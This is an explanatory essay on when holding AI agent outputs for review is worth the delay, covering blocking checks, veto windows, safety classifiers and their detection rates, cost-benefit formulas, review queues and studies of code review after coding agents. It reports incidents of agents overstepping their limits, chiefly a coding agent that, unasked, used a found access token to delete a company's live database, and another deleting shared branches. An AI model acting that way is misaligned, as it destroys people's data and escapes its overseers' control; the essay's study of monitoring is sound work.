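# Slowing AI down for review: when a delay is worth its cost

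## Where a check can sit between an AI system's output and its effect

An AI system's output has no effect until, for example, a customer reads the answer, a company runs the new code or a bank moves the money. The deployer, the organisation or person that puts the system to use, can let that happen at once or hold the output until a person or another program has checked it. Holding the output increases what engineers call *latency*, the time between an output and its effect.

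The user of a chatbot that only answers questions checks its output without thinking about it, by reading the answer before deciding what to do. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by itself, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment account, and its actions take effect directly, without this check. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by contributors from industry, universities and civil society, starts from this difference. Because the agent's own actions cause the incident, monitoring should focus on the moments around each action.

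### One deletion, from proposal to effect

A company might ask an agent to delete customer records more than seven years old. The agent finds the table that holds the records, writes a DELETE FROM command, and sends it to the database, which deletes them. Nothing in the database changes until the agent sends the command, so the deployer can stop the deletion before then without losing any records.

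A *blocking check* is one that an output must pass before it takes effect. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a simple program that runs on the user's own computer and compares each of an agent's commands with a set of written rules. Under its default rules, the agent may read files in its own workspace. The program refuses a DROP TABLE command, which deletes a whole table, and returns the verdict "ask" for a DELETE FROM command. Asking is a form of *escalation*, sending an output to a human reviewer instead of deciding it automatically. Here, a database administrator would approve or refuse the command. The opening words of a command show that it deletes something, but not whether seven years was the right cut-off or whether the company's lawyers still need the older files.

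A blocking check also has to be on the path that the action takes. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs around customer-facing agents. The filter holds each user's request and each agent's reply until a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories, here acceptable and unacceptable) has passed it. It does not inspect what the agent does in between. Such a filter around the agent in the example would pass a reasonable request to clear old records and the later message that the job was done, but it would not check the deletion itself.

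Something close to the example happened on 24 April 2026. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. Nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and used an access token it had found on the user's machine. Anyone who deleted stored data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used the programming interface, the route for automated scripts, where deletions ran at once and could not be undone.

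Railway's 48 hours are a *veto window*, a fixed delay during which somebody can still stop an approved output. After the incident, as Tom's Hardware also reported, the company extended the window to its programming interface. A veto window suits deletions well, because hardly anybody is waiting for old records to disappear and a two-day delay does little harm. It suits refunds badly, because a customer is waiting for the money. It also helps only if the deployer checks what is pending. If nobody notices the deletion, it still goes through two days later.

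After a deletion has run, the deployer can still do *after-the-fact review*, in which somebody reads the log, finds the mistake and repairs what they can. Its value depends on *reversibility*, the share of the damage that the deployer can still undo when the mistake is found. Deleting a table that has a fresh backup is almost fully reversible, while sending a confidential file to a stranger is hardly reversible. Partnership on AI classes payments, sent messages and deleted or overwritten data as irreversible, and work inside a closed test environment as reversible. The PocketOS deletion was partly reversible. The backups seemed to have vanished along with the database, but Railway, which keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, recovered the data. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), gives the outage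 as 30 hours, which recovering the data could not undo.

Some actions take long enough that a check can run during them. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for agents in regulated businesses, has a gate before the action, a monitor during it, an auditor after it, and a router that sends certain cases to a person. A monitor could halt a slow deletion after the first thousand rows of a million. The design also ties the time a person has to answer to how long the action stays reversible. This seems right, because an administrator's refusal does little good an hour after the last backup has expired. The evidence for the design comes from a simulated purchasing task, where no forbidden purchase got through as long as the rules were exactly right. That result is close to true by construction. When Besanson added errors to the rules and their enforcement, violations rose with the errors.

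### People, programs and selections

A person or a program can do the checking at any of these points. The most obvious difference between them is *throughput*, the number of outputs each can check in a given time. An administrator who needs five minutes for each deletion can check twelve an hour, while a classifier can check thousands.

Two more numbers describe how good a check is. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful outputs that it catches, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless outputs that it stops or flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both kinds of error for the classifier in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, a detection rate of 83%. It raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. In one incident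 of the kind the company wants the classifier to stop, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program. The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

The 17% figure is rough because it represents only about nine of 52 cases. A detection rate also depends on both the check and the test cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 89% on a different set of cases.

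The deployer must also choose between checking every action and checking a selection. Claude Code's classifier checks a selection. File reads and searches skip it because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skip it because the user can review them later in the project's version history. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through the classifier before they run. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts work for human reviewers in a similar way. Read-only operations need no approval, low-risk changes need one person's approval, and deletions, payments and messages to outsiders need something stricter. Abdelwahab likewise recommends slowing destructive actions and keeping recoverable ones fast. In the running example, the agent's searches would go ahead and only the deletion would wait.

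Many deployers use an automated checker followed by a human one. In Claude Code, a classifier normally approves or blocks the agent's actions, and a blocked agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

### How long the checks take

Automated checks can be very fast, but the quickest ones give a human reviewer little information. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two checks that run at every step of an agent's work. Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose safety classifier, returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so a person who follows up must examine the whole situation from scratch. SAFETY SENTRY decides whether to execute the step, ask a person or refuse. It gives a reason for its decision and, when it asks a person, writes a question for them.

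Human reviewers take longer, and sometimes they don't answer. AWS plans for approvals that take minutes or hours, and advises setting a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system blocks the action. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets tighter targets for monitoring the company's own models during training and testing. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they can't, they must pause the work.

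The longest delays apply to whole models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its safety testing before any release of Astra, then an upcoming model, because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its safeguards.

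| Check | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 0.2 milliseconds per command | *AgentWall* |
| Classifier with a bare verdict | 0.15 seconds per step | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
| Guard model that gives reasons | 1.57 seconds per step | *SAFETY SENTRY* |
| Alert, then a decision by staff | up to an hour, as a target | OpenAI |
| A colleague's approval | minutes or hours | AWS |
| Veto window on deletions | 48 hours | Abdelwahab |
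| Training pause to test safeguards | two weeks | OpenAI |

The longest of these delays is about six billion times as long as the shortest. Whether a given delay is short enough depends on how fast the harm unfolds. A response that takes an hour is fast enough for an intrusion that goes on all weekend, but too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

Delays also add up over a task. In the SAFETY SENTRY measurements, the agent took 3.75 seconds per step, so a hundred-step task would take a little over six minutes without checks. Running the guard model at every step would bring that to about nine minutes. Having a colleague spend ten minutes on every step would bring it to almost seventeen hours, which is the practical reason nobody proposes human approval of everything an agent does. Even a check that adds no wait uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly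 20% as much as the monitored models use to run.

### Why the choice has become pressing

Software teams were early to find that review could not keep up with AI output, because they already reviewed each other's work. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace by accident, because senior engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it. An agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

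*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half of them had seen pull requests per developer rise by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a developer submits for review before merging it. Asked for the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, 45% named review capacity. That figure deserves some caution because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote.

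One mistake a deployer can make under this pressure is to wait for checks that catch very little. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine requests for approval, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The other 910 interrupted their work for a check that gave them no protection. AWS warns that when every action goes to a person for approval, reviewers may approve outputs without examining them. However, Anthropic was arguing for its own automated alternative, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. An administrator who could lose a live database may well do better.

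The opposite mistake is to skip a check that would have prevented lasting damage. Railway already offered an undo for deletions on its website. If the programming interface had offered it too, PocketOS would probably have been back at work long before the thirty hours were up.

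## Calculating whether a check is worth the wait

To avoid both mistakes, a deployer can compare the loss a check would prevent with the cost of making every output wait for it. The comparison requires eight numbers. Some will be guesses, but rough estimates are often enough to decide.

### The break-even rule

In an invented example, a company that sells office furniture has an AI agent write price quotes for business customers. One quote in 200 contains a serious mistake, such as a double discount. The company honours its quotes, so each mistake costs it $4,000 on average. Here the chance that an output is harmful, p, is 0.5%, and the average loss, L, is $4,000. If every quote goes out unchecked, mistakes cost the company an average of p·L, or $20, per quote.

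The company could have a clerk read each quote before it goes out. If the clerk's detection rate is d, the check prevents an average loss of p·d·L per quote. It also costs something:

- The clerk spends three minutes on each quote, which costs c = $2.
- Every quote waits, including the good ones. An hour's delay costs w = $6, because a few customers buy elsewhere in the meantime. With a wait of T = half an hour, that makes w·T = $3.
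- The clerk wrongly stops a share f = 3% of the good quotes, and each false alarm costs k = $10 in rechecking and rewriting. Since a share 1 − p of all quotes are good, this adds (1 − p)·f·k, or about 30 cents.

The check pays when the loss it prevents is larger than these costs together:

p·d·L > c + w·T + (1 − p)·f·k

In the example, the left-hand side is $20 times d and the right-hand side is about $5.30, so the check is worth the wait only if the clerk catches more than about 26.5% of the bad quotes.

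A careful reader can easily reach that rate, but it is about twice the 13.6% that the paid testers caught in Anthropic's study of approval requests. The table compares a clerk who catches 13.6% of bad quotes with one who catches 80%, over 1,000 quotes, five of them bad.

| Per 1,000 quotes | Clerk catches 13.6% | Clerk catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | $2,720 | $16,000 |
| Clerk's time | $2,000 | $2,000 |
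| Waiting | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| False alarms | $300 | $300 |
| Result | $2,580 worse off | $10,700 better off |

The careless clerk probably approves nearly everything and so raises fewer false alarms than the table shows. Even with no false alarms, the company would lose $2,280.

A check helps more when the answer comes faster. The careless clerk's check is worth the wait if it takes less than about four minutes, while the careful clerk's is worth a wait of up to about two and a quarter hours. So a deployer can't judge whether a delay is worthwhile without knowing the check's detection rate.

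The answer also changes as the agent improves. If fewer than about one in 600 quotes were bad, even the careful clerk would cost more than they saved, assuming the remaining mistakes were no more expensive than the old ones.

### Information that could change the decision

The decision analyst Ronald Howard explained in *Information Value Theory* (1966) why a check that rarely changes a decision is worth little. Howard imagined a builder bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and worked out the most the builder should pay to learn the lowest rival bid beforehand. That amount is the builder's expected profit with the knowledge minus the expected profit without it. If the builder would make the same bid whatever the rival bid was, the two profits are equal and the knowledge is worth nothing.

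A clerk who approves every quote is like a spy whose news never changes the bid. The same is true of a careful clerk whose objections go into a file that nobody opens until the quotes have gone out. In both cases, the company delays its quotes and then sends exactly what it would have sent without the check.

An approval can change what the agent is authorised to do as well as what the deployer believes. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for deciding when an assistant should ask, help or stay out of the way, counts this as a separate way for an answer to matter. A customer's consent to a payment can be worth waiting for even when the agent was already sure of the answer.

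Howard compares deciding with the information to the best decision available without it, which isn't always to let the output through. Suppose the average quote earns the furniture company $15 before any mistakes. Unchecked quotes lose an average of $20 each to mistakes, so without a clerk the company should not let the agent write quotes. With the careful clerk, the remaining mistakes and the cost of checking come to about $9.30 per quote, so the agent becomes worth using, a benefit that anyone counting only the delay would miss.

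*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies Howard's reasoning to a helper who is sometimes wrong. After a failure, a robot can carry out the repair based on its diagnosis or first ask a person one question. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, it has an expected cost of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. If its diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the expected cost is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act.

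The robot should stop asking once its accuracy reaches 59% if the penalty for a question is 3 units, or 24% if the penalty is 6. If the penalty is 10, it should never ask. These thresholds apply to the robot's own accuracy, even if a better diagnostic program exists. Similarly, the furniture company needs p for its own agent writing its own quotes, and a model's score on someone else's benchmark is a poor substitute.

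### Acting first and reviewing later

Instead of checking each quote before sending it or not checking at all, the company could send it immediately and have the clerk check it afterwards. If the clerk finds a mistake, the company phones the customer and withdraws the quote. Some customers accept this, but others have already signed by then.

Call the detection rate of the later review d' and the share of the loss that the company can still recover r, the reversibility. Later review prevents a loss of p·L·d'·r per quote and costs the clerk's time, c, but nobody waits for it. Assume also that a false alarm costs nothing once the quote has gone out, since the clerk takes a second look and leaves it alone. Because the company pays c either way, c drops out of the comparison, and waiting wins when

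p·L·(d − d'·r) > w·T + (1 − p)·f·k

With the earlier numbers, the right-hand side is about $3.30. If the clerk catches 80% of bad quotes whether the check happens before or after sending, the left-hand side is $16 × (1 − r), so waiting is better when r is below about 79%. Waiting is better by $4.70 per quote if the company can recover half of a typical loss, but acting first is better by $1.70 if it can recover 90%.

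A check that isn't worth waiting for can therefore still be worth doing later. The careless clerk, with a detection rate of 13.6%, never justifies a half-hour delay. Having the same clerk read the quotes afterwards would narrowly cover the $2 cost if the company could recover more than about 74% of each loss.

Deployers can also change r, as Railway does for deleted data with its 48-hour veto window. Abdelwahab explains that the company now delays the deletion of backups too. These delays help whenever somebody notices a mistaken deletion in time, even if a reviewer would not have stopped it. Improving r may well be cheaper than improving d, at least for data, because a company can keep an extra copy of a table. It has no similar way to undo quoting a price to a customer.

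### Why irreversibility makes waiting worth more

Environmental economists studied this choice long before it arose with software. Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can by itself be a reason to restrict the project. In their model, which Fisher (1997) restates in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, an owner can develop a piece of land now, or leave it alone and decide again later. Development is permanent, and by the later date the owner will know how much the untouched land is worth.

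The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives numbers for a forest that may be valuable or ordinary. Preserving it throughout is worth 320 if it is valuable and 60 if it is ordinary. Clearing it in the second period is worth 140 either way. If the odds are even, an owner who has ruled out clearing immediately and must fix the whole plan today would choose preservation and expect 190, the average of 320 and 60. An owner who waits to find out would preserve a valuable forest and clear an ordinary one, and so expects 230, the average of 320 and 140.

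The extra 40 is the option value. In general, option value is the expected value of the best choice made after learning, minus the value of the best choice made before learning. It can't be negative, because the owner can always stick to the original plan. It also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

Fisher draws two conclusions from the model: postponing has value only because the owner learns something in the meantime, and the information has value only because the owner can still postpone. A deployer learns nothing from a veto window that nobody watches, and even a perfect report on a confidential file can't help the deployer decide whether to send it if the file has already gone to a stranger.

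In the furniture company's formula, irreversibility is 1 − r. If the company could recover every loss in full and the clerk caught errors equally well before and after sending a quote, waiting would gain nothing. Each drop of ten percentage points in reversibility adds $1.60 per quote to the value of waiting.

The analogy with land is weaker in one respect. According to Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anybody develops the land. With AI outputs, acting often produces the information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes this in its calculation for an assistant whose user can correct the result. The assistant learns from the correction, so trying has some of the value of asking a question.

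The same could happen with quotes. If customers' replies helped the clerk find 95% of the mistakes afterwards, compared with 80% beforehand, sending the quotes first would be better once the company could recover more than about 67% of the loss.

A bigger difficulty is specifying r. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in some sense irreversible. In the PocketOS case, r was high for the data but zero for the thirty-hour outage.

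The deployer may not know r in advance either. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway's first messages to PocketOS indicated that Railway could not recover the data.

The error can also go the other way. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported that an AI agent with access to a production server had deleted the finished season of a Swedish competition show. The backup system had failed, so the makers had to recut the whole season from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI. Either way, anyone who had estimated r from the existence of a backup would have been badly wrong. A deployer should count on a backup only after restoring something from it.

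### What a delay costs

The break-even rule, with its single figure of $6 an hour, combines several costs. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) separate them in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, which models several agents sharing one person's attention. The person bears one cost when a question interrupts them and another when they spend time answering it. If the agent finds the answer itself and withdraws the question, the person is spared the time of answering but has still been interrupted. Delay is a further cost, which builds up until the task is finished.

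Their analysis also gives a reason to ask early. An agent can do other work while it waits for an answer, so the check delays it less. The furniture company's agent could send the clerk the price calculation first and spend the next twenty minutes on the delivery plan. The check would then add ten minutes instead of thirty, and the clerk would need to catch only about 16.5% of the bad quotes to make it worth the wait.

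Delaying some outputs is harmful in itself. A clot that blocks one of the brain's large arteries does more damage the longer it stays, and doctors can often remove it by thrombectomy, pulling it out through a catheter. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports a randomised trial of software that searches scans for such clots. Among 243 treated patients, the software made thrombectomy start 11 minutes sooner. Requiring a radiologist to confirm every alert before it was sent would lose some of those minutes.

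The alerts are often wrong, though. *Impact of an automated large vessel occlusion detection tool on clinical workflow* reports a before-and-after comparison in which the software found 96% of the clots, but only 53% of its alerts were correct. Holding 100 alerts for confirmation would spare the stroke team up to 47 needless calls and delay the care of 53 patients who have a clot. The alert should go out at once unless a needless call is about as bad as the extra delay to a stroke patient. Sending alerts without confirmation is easier to accept because they only summon people, and doctors still look at the scan before they operate, which is the irreversible step.

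The same comparison suggests that not every saved minute should count as a benefit. With the tool, radiologists' reports arrived after an average of 22 minutes instead of 31, but treatment started no sooner, and patients' stroke scores at discharge were better before the tool was introduced. The study's design can't establish that the tool made any patient worse, but the findings suggest that w should measure delay to the final result, because a nine-minute delay at a step nobody is waiting for does little harm.

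Radiologists can also avoid much of the conflict by letting AI change the order in which they read scans. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a deployment in which AI cut the median time to detect bleeding in the brain from 512 minutes to 19. A person still reads every scan, but reads the ones the software flags as urgent sooner. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites an analysis of 38 studies in which software that reordered the reading list cut turnaround times by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed a notification. However, an urgent patient whom the software fails to flag may wait longer than before, and the review lists this as an open problem.

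The same calculation applies to blocking a fraud in progress. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a thief is taking $200 a minute from an account, a reviewer needs ten minutes to confirm a freeze, and freezing an honest customer's account causes $50 worth of trouble. Waiting costs $2,000 whenever the alarm is genuine. Even if only one alarm in 20 were genuine, waiting would cost an average of $100 per alarm, compared with $47.50 for freezing at once. The bank should freeze the account first and review the decision straight afterwards, because it can lift a freeze in seconds but may never recover the money.

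The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate policy. Waiting for better science avoids spending that can't be recovered, but the warming in the meantime may be irreversible too. A deployer who treats holding an output as the safe choice forgets that conditions can get worse during the delay.

### The inputs that are hard to estimate

A deployer can read the delay T from a log and work out c from the reviewers' hours or the computing bill. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as deploying it. Rechecking a sample of stopped outputs lets the deployer estimate the number of false alarms. The cost of delay, w, is harder to estimate, since customers who give up rarely explain why.

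The harm rate p and the detection rate d are even harder to estimate, because some harmful outputs get past the check and cause damage that no one traces back to them. Counting only the harmful outputs that are caught makes p look too low and d too high. The deployer can estimate p by examining a random sample of outputs far more thoroughly than usual, and d by planting known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers find.

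Rare, very large losses are the worst problem. Suppose one quote in 100,000 contains an error that would cost the furniture company $2 million, perhaps a contract term that binds it for years. This adds $20 per quote to the expected loss, as much as all the ordinary mistakes together. Yet after 10,000 quotes there is a 90% chance that no such error has happened, in which case the company's records would contain no sign of the risk.

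If the clerk is as likely to notice this error as any other mistake, including it halves the break-even detection rate, from 26.5% to about 13.2%. Employing the careless clerk, which clearly wasted money in the table, now just about covers its cost. Whether a weak check is worth its cost can therefore depend entirely on an event that the deployer has never seen.

An average may also be the wrong measure for such a loss. A large insurer could treat a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $2 million as a cost of $20. The same loss would bankrupt a furniture company with $500,000 in the bank, and its creditors would bear the rest. L also depends on whose losses the deployer counts. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS builds software for car rental businesses. A database outage at such a supplier is a problem for its customers too.

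Good estimates of ordinary losses are still just as important. The OECD chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified somewhat more conservation, but valuing the forests correctly mattered considerably more. A deployer whose estimate of L is off by a factor of ten should fix that before refining anything else.

When nobody can estimate the probability of the disaster, the deployer can instead calculate how likely it would have to be for the check to be worth its cost. If the disaster would cost $2 million and a clerk catches 80% of errors, the $5.30 check pays for itself if the disaster would otherwise happen more often than about once in 300,000 quotes, even ignoring the benefit of catching ordinary mistakes. The company's managers can probably say whether they would bet on the true rate being lower than that, even if they can't estimate it.

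## How reviewers' capacity sets the length of the delay

The furniture company's clerk needs three minutes to read a quote, but the break-even rule included a half-hour wait for every quote. Each quote spends the other 27 minutes waiting behind other quotes. This waiting time depends on how many quotes the agent writes and how many the clerk can read, and it grows much faster than the number of quotes.

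### Review as a queue

Suppose a reviewer can check ten items an hour on average, and the items arrive at random moments. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its review:

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a reviewer can handle 10 items an hour and 8 arrive, the average delay is 1/(10 − 8) hours, or half an hour. If 9.6 arrive, it is 1/0.4, or 2.5 hours, so 20% more work makes the delay five times as long. If more than 10 arrive each hour, the backlog and the delay grow without limit.

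| Items arriving per hour | Reviewer's idle time | Average time per item | Items waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 10% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.6 | 4% | 2.5 hours | 24 |
| 9.9 | 1% | 10 hours | 99 |

The delay climbs so steeply because a reviewer can't use idle minutes to review items that haven't arrived yet. Items that arrive at random sometimes bunch up, and the reviewer needs spare capacity to clear them. With 8 new items an hour, the reviewer works off a backlog at two items an hour, so four extra items take two hours to clear. With 9.6 new items an hour, the same four take ten hours, and another bunch will probably arrive before then. A manager who fills a reviewer's idle time to avoid waste will make everything wait longer.

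The furniture company's clerk can read 20 quotes an hour, so the wait is half an hour when the agent writes 18 an hour. The careful clerk's check was worth a wait of up to about two and a quarter hours, which the queue reaches when the agent writes just under 19.6 quotes an hour. An increase of about 9% in the agent's output would therefore turn a check that gains the company $10.70 per quote into one that loses money.

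The formula assumes one reviewer who takes items in order of arrival, works around the clock and spends widely varying amounts of time on them. If every item took exactly six minutes, the average time at 9.6 arrivals an hour would fall from 2.5 hours to 1.3. Bursts of arrivals make the wait longer. If 20 agents all finish overnight, the last of their 20 outputs waits two hours in the morning, even if few others arrive that day.

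The formula also leaves out repeat reviews, though an item usually returns to the queue when a reviewer asks for changes. If a share s of submissions returns, an item's total time in review becomes 1/(capacity × (1 − s) − arrivals), not counting the time its author spends on the changes. With a capacity of ten items an hour and eight new items arriving each hour, that time is half an hour if nothing comes back and an hour if 10% does, while at 20% the reviewer never catches up.

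Finally, the formula treats reviewers' capacity as fixed, but reviewers can work faster when the queue is long. This shortens the delay, though they may miss more errors.

After engineers at Assembled, a software company, adopted coding agents, the median time before a pull request got its first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16, according to *Code review bottlenecks* by the company's co-founder (Wang, 2026). The engineers opened more pull requests but merged only slightly more, and it was becoming normal for one of them to have dozens waiting.

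### The queue after firms adopted coding agents

One company's figures can't show whether the agents caused the longer wait. The best evidence on that comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work. The August version of their paper covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and about 300 million events, such as code submissions, completed tasks and meetings.

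Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms having adopted coding agents at different times. They compare the change at firms that had just adopted with the change over the same period at firms that had not adopted yet or never did. Subtracting one change from the other removes whatever affected all the firms alike and leaves the effect of the agents, provided that the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. They defend this assumption by pointing out that security checks, legal approval and trial runs take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with growth. The assumption could still fail if firms that hurried to adopt agents were changing other things too.

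In the August version, agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks that firms closed in Jira, a task-tracking program. Firms close a task once its code is in use. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The firms might have been finishing fewer but larger tasks, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted length did not change.

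They attribute the gap to code review. Reviews took longer, more pull requests needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. The French developer news site Developpez.com, in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, reports that review time rose 49% and requests for revision nearly doubled.

A new version of the paper followed on 14 November. According to the software writer Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the new version covers 655 firms, 720,542 engineers and 445 million events, and its data run five months longer.

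| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | no significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |

Every effect is larger in the November version. This could be because the agents were better, people had more practice with them, or the set of firms was different, and the totals don't separate these explanations. In both versions, much of the extra code did not become finished work.

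The November version also splits the delay to pull requests into the wait for a reviewer, which grew by 59.9%, and the review itself, which took 58.5% longer. If the reviewers and the kind of work had not changed, a longer queue would have lengthened only the wait. The longer reviews suggest that the work had become harder to approve.

### Longer reviews and no rise in reported bugs

When reviewers at these firms had more code to review, they took longer over each pull request, wrote 38.6% more comments on it and sent more work back. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and the estimated change was slightly below zero. Woodruff had argued two days earlier that most teams under this pressure approve outputs without examining them (*rubber-stamping*), but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

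Developers produced far more code, and Chen and Stratton say its quality was lower, but users and testers did not report more bugs. The most likely explanation is that reviewers caught many of the extra bugs, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on human review.

How much more work reviewers did on each change is less certain. Woodruff reports an estimate by Chen and Stratton that firms cut coding labour by 22.7% and increased review labour by 43.4%. Because the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, review labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. If the figures are comparable, a good part of the increase in review time probably came from pull requests going back and forth between reviewer and author, and only a small part from extra reading.

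The paper has other limits. Its count of bug reports gives a misplaced button the same weight as a lost database, and it has no data on outages. Some bugs also take months to surface. Woodruff points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

Stricter approval rules, as well as worse code, may have made reviews longer. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) suggests that firms may have tightened their rules after outages. One of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said that after AI-written code caused outages, the company required a senior engineer to approve all of it.

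Review elsewhere can be much looser. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 agent-written pull requests that developers merged into public projects in May and early June 2026. Of these, 44.3% had no recorded human reviewer. The median time to merge for pull requests by OpenAI's Codex was 11 minutes. The sample is small, and a developer working alone may have read the code without recording a review. Still, the Jellyfish customers that reviewed carefully were firms that already had reviewers and a habit of using them.

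Chen and Stratton's November version ends with a simulation of the years to 2031. If review keeps its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Any model in which every change needs a reviewer will show this levelling-off, because output can't outgrow review for long. The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend on five years of progress that nobody has observed. Even so, a gap that large gives managers a strong reason to hurry reviewers.

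### How much of the extra code reaches users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing and reviewing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They measured the tools' effect at successive stages of the work, from lines of code to finished releases.

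Three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own) together raised the number of commits, or saved changes to a program, by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. The release figure excludes agents that work on their own because they can't publish a release.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to what economists call weak links. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and coordinating. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At 0.25, if code became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would use only about 2.5%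 more code for each hour of effort.

In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the elasticity of 0.25. The 0.75 means that, for small changes, each 1% rise in one stage's output raises the next stage's by about 0.75%. For very large increases, the first term vanishes and the factor approaches 1.59, so even unlimited free code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%.

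Applying the formula stage by stage to autocomplete, which helps only with the writing of code, gives roughly what Demirer and colleagues measured:

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula | Agents alongside a developer, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | starting point | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
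| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because Demirer and colleagues chose the two parameters to match these same figures. They call the exercise suggestive. When they applied the formula to agents that work alongside a developer, it greatly underestimated the gains in files, commits and pull requests. Such agents also help with the later stages, so the bottleneck moves as the tools improve.

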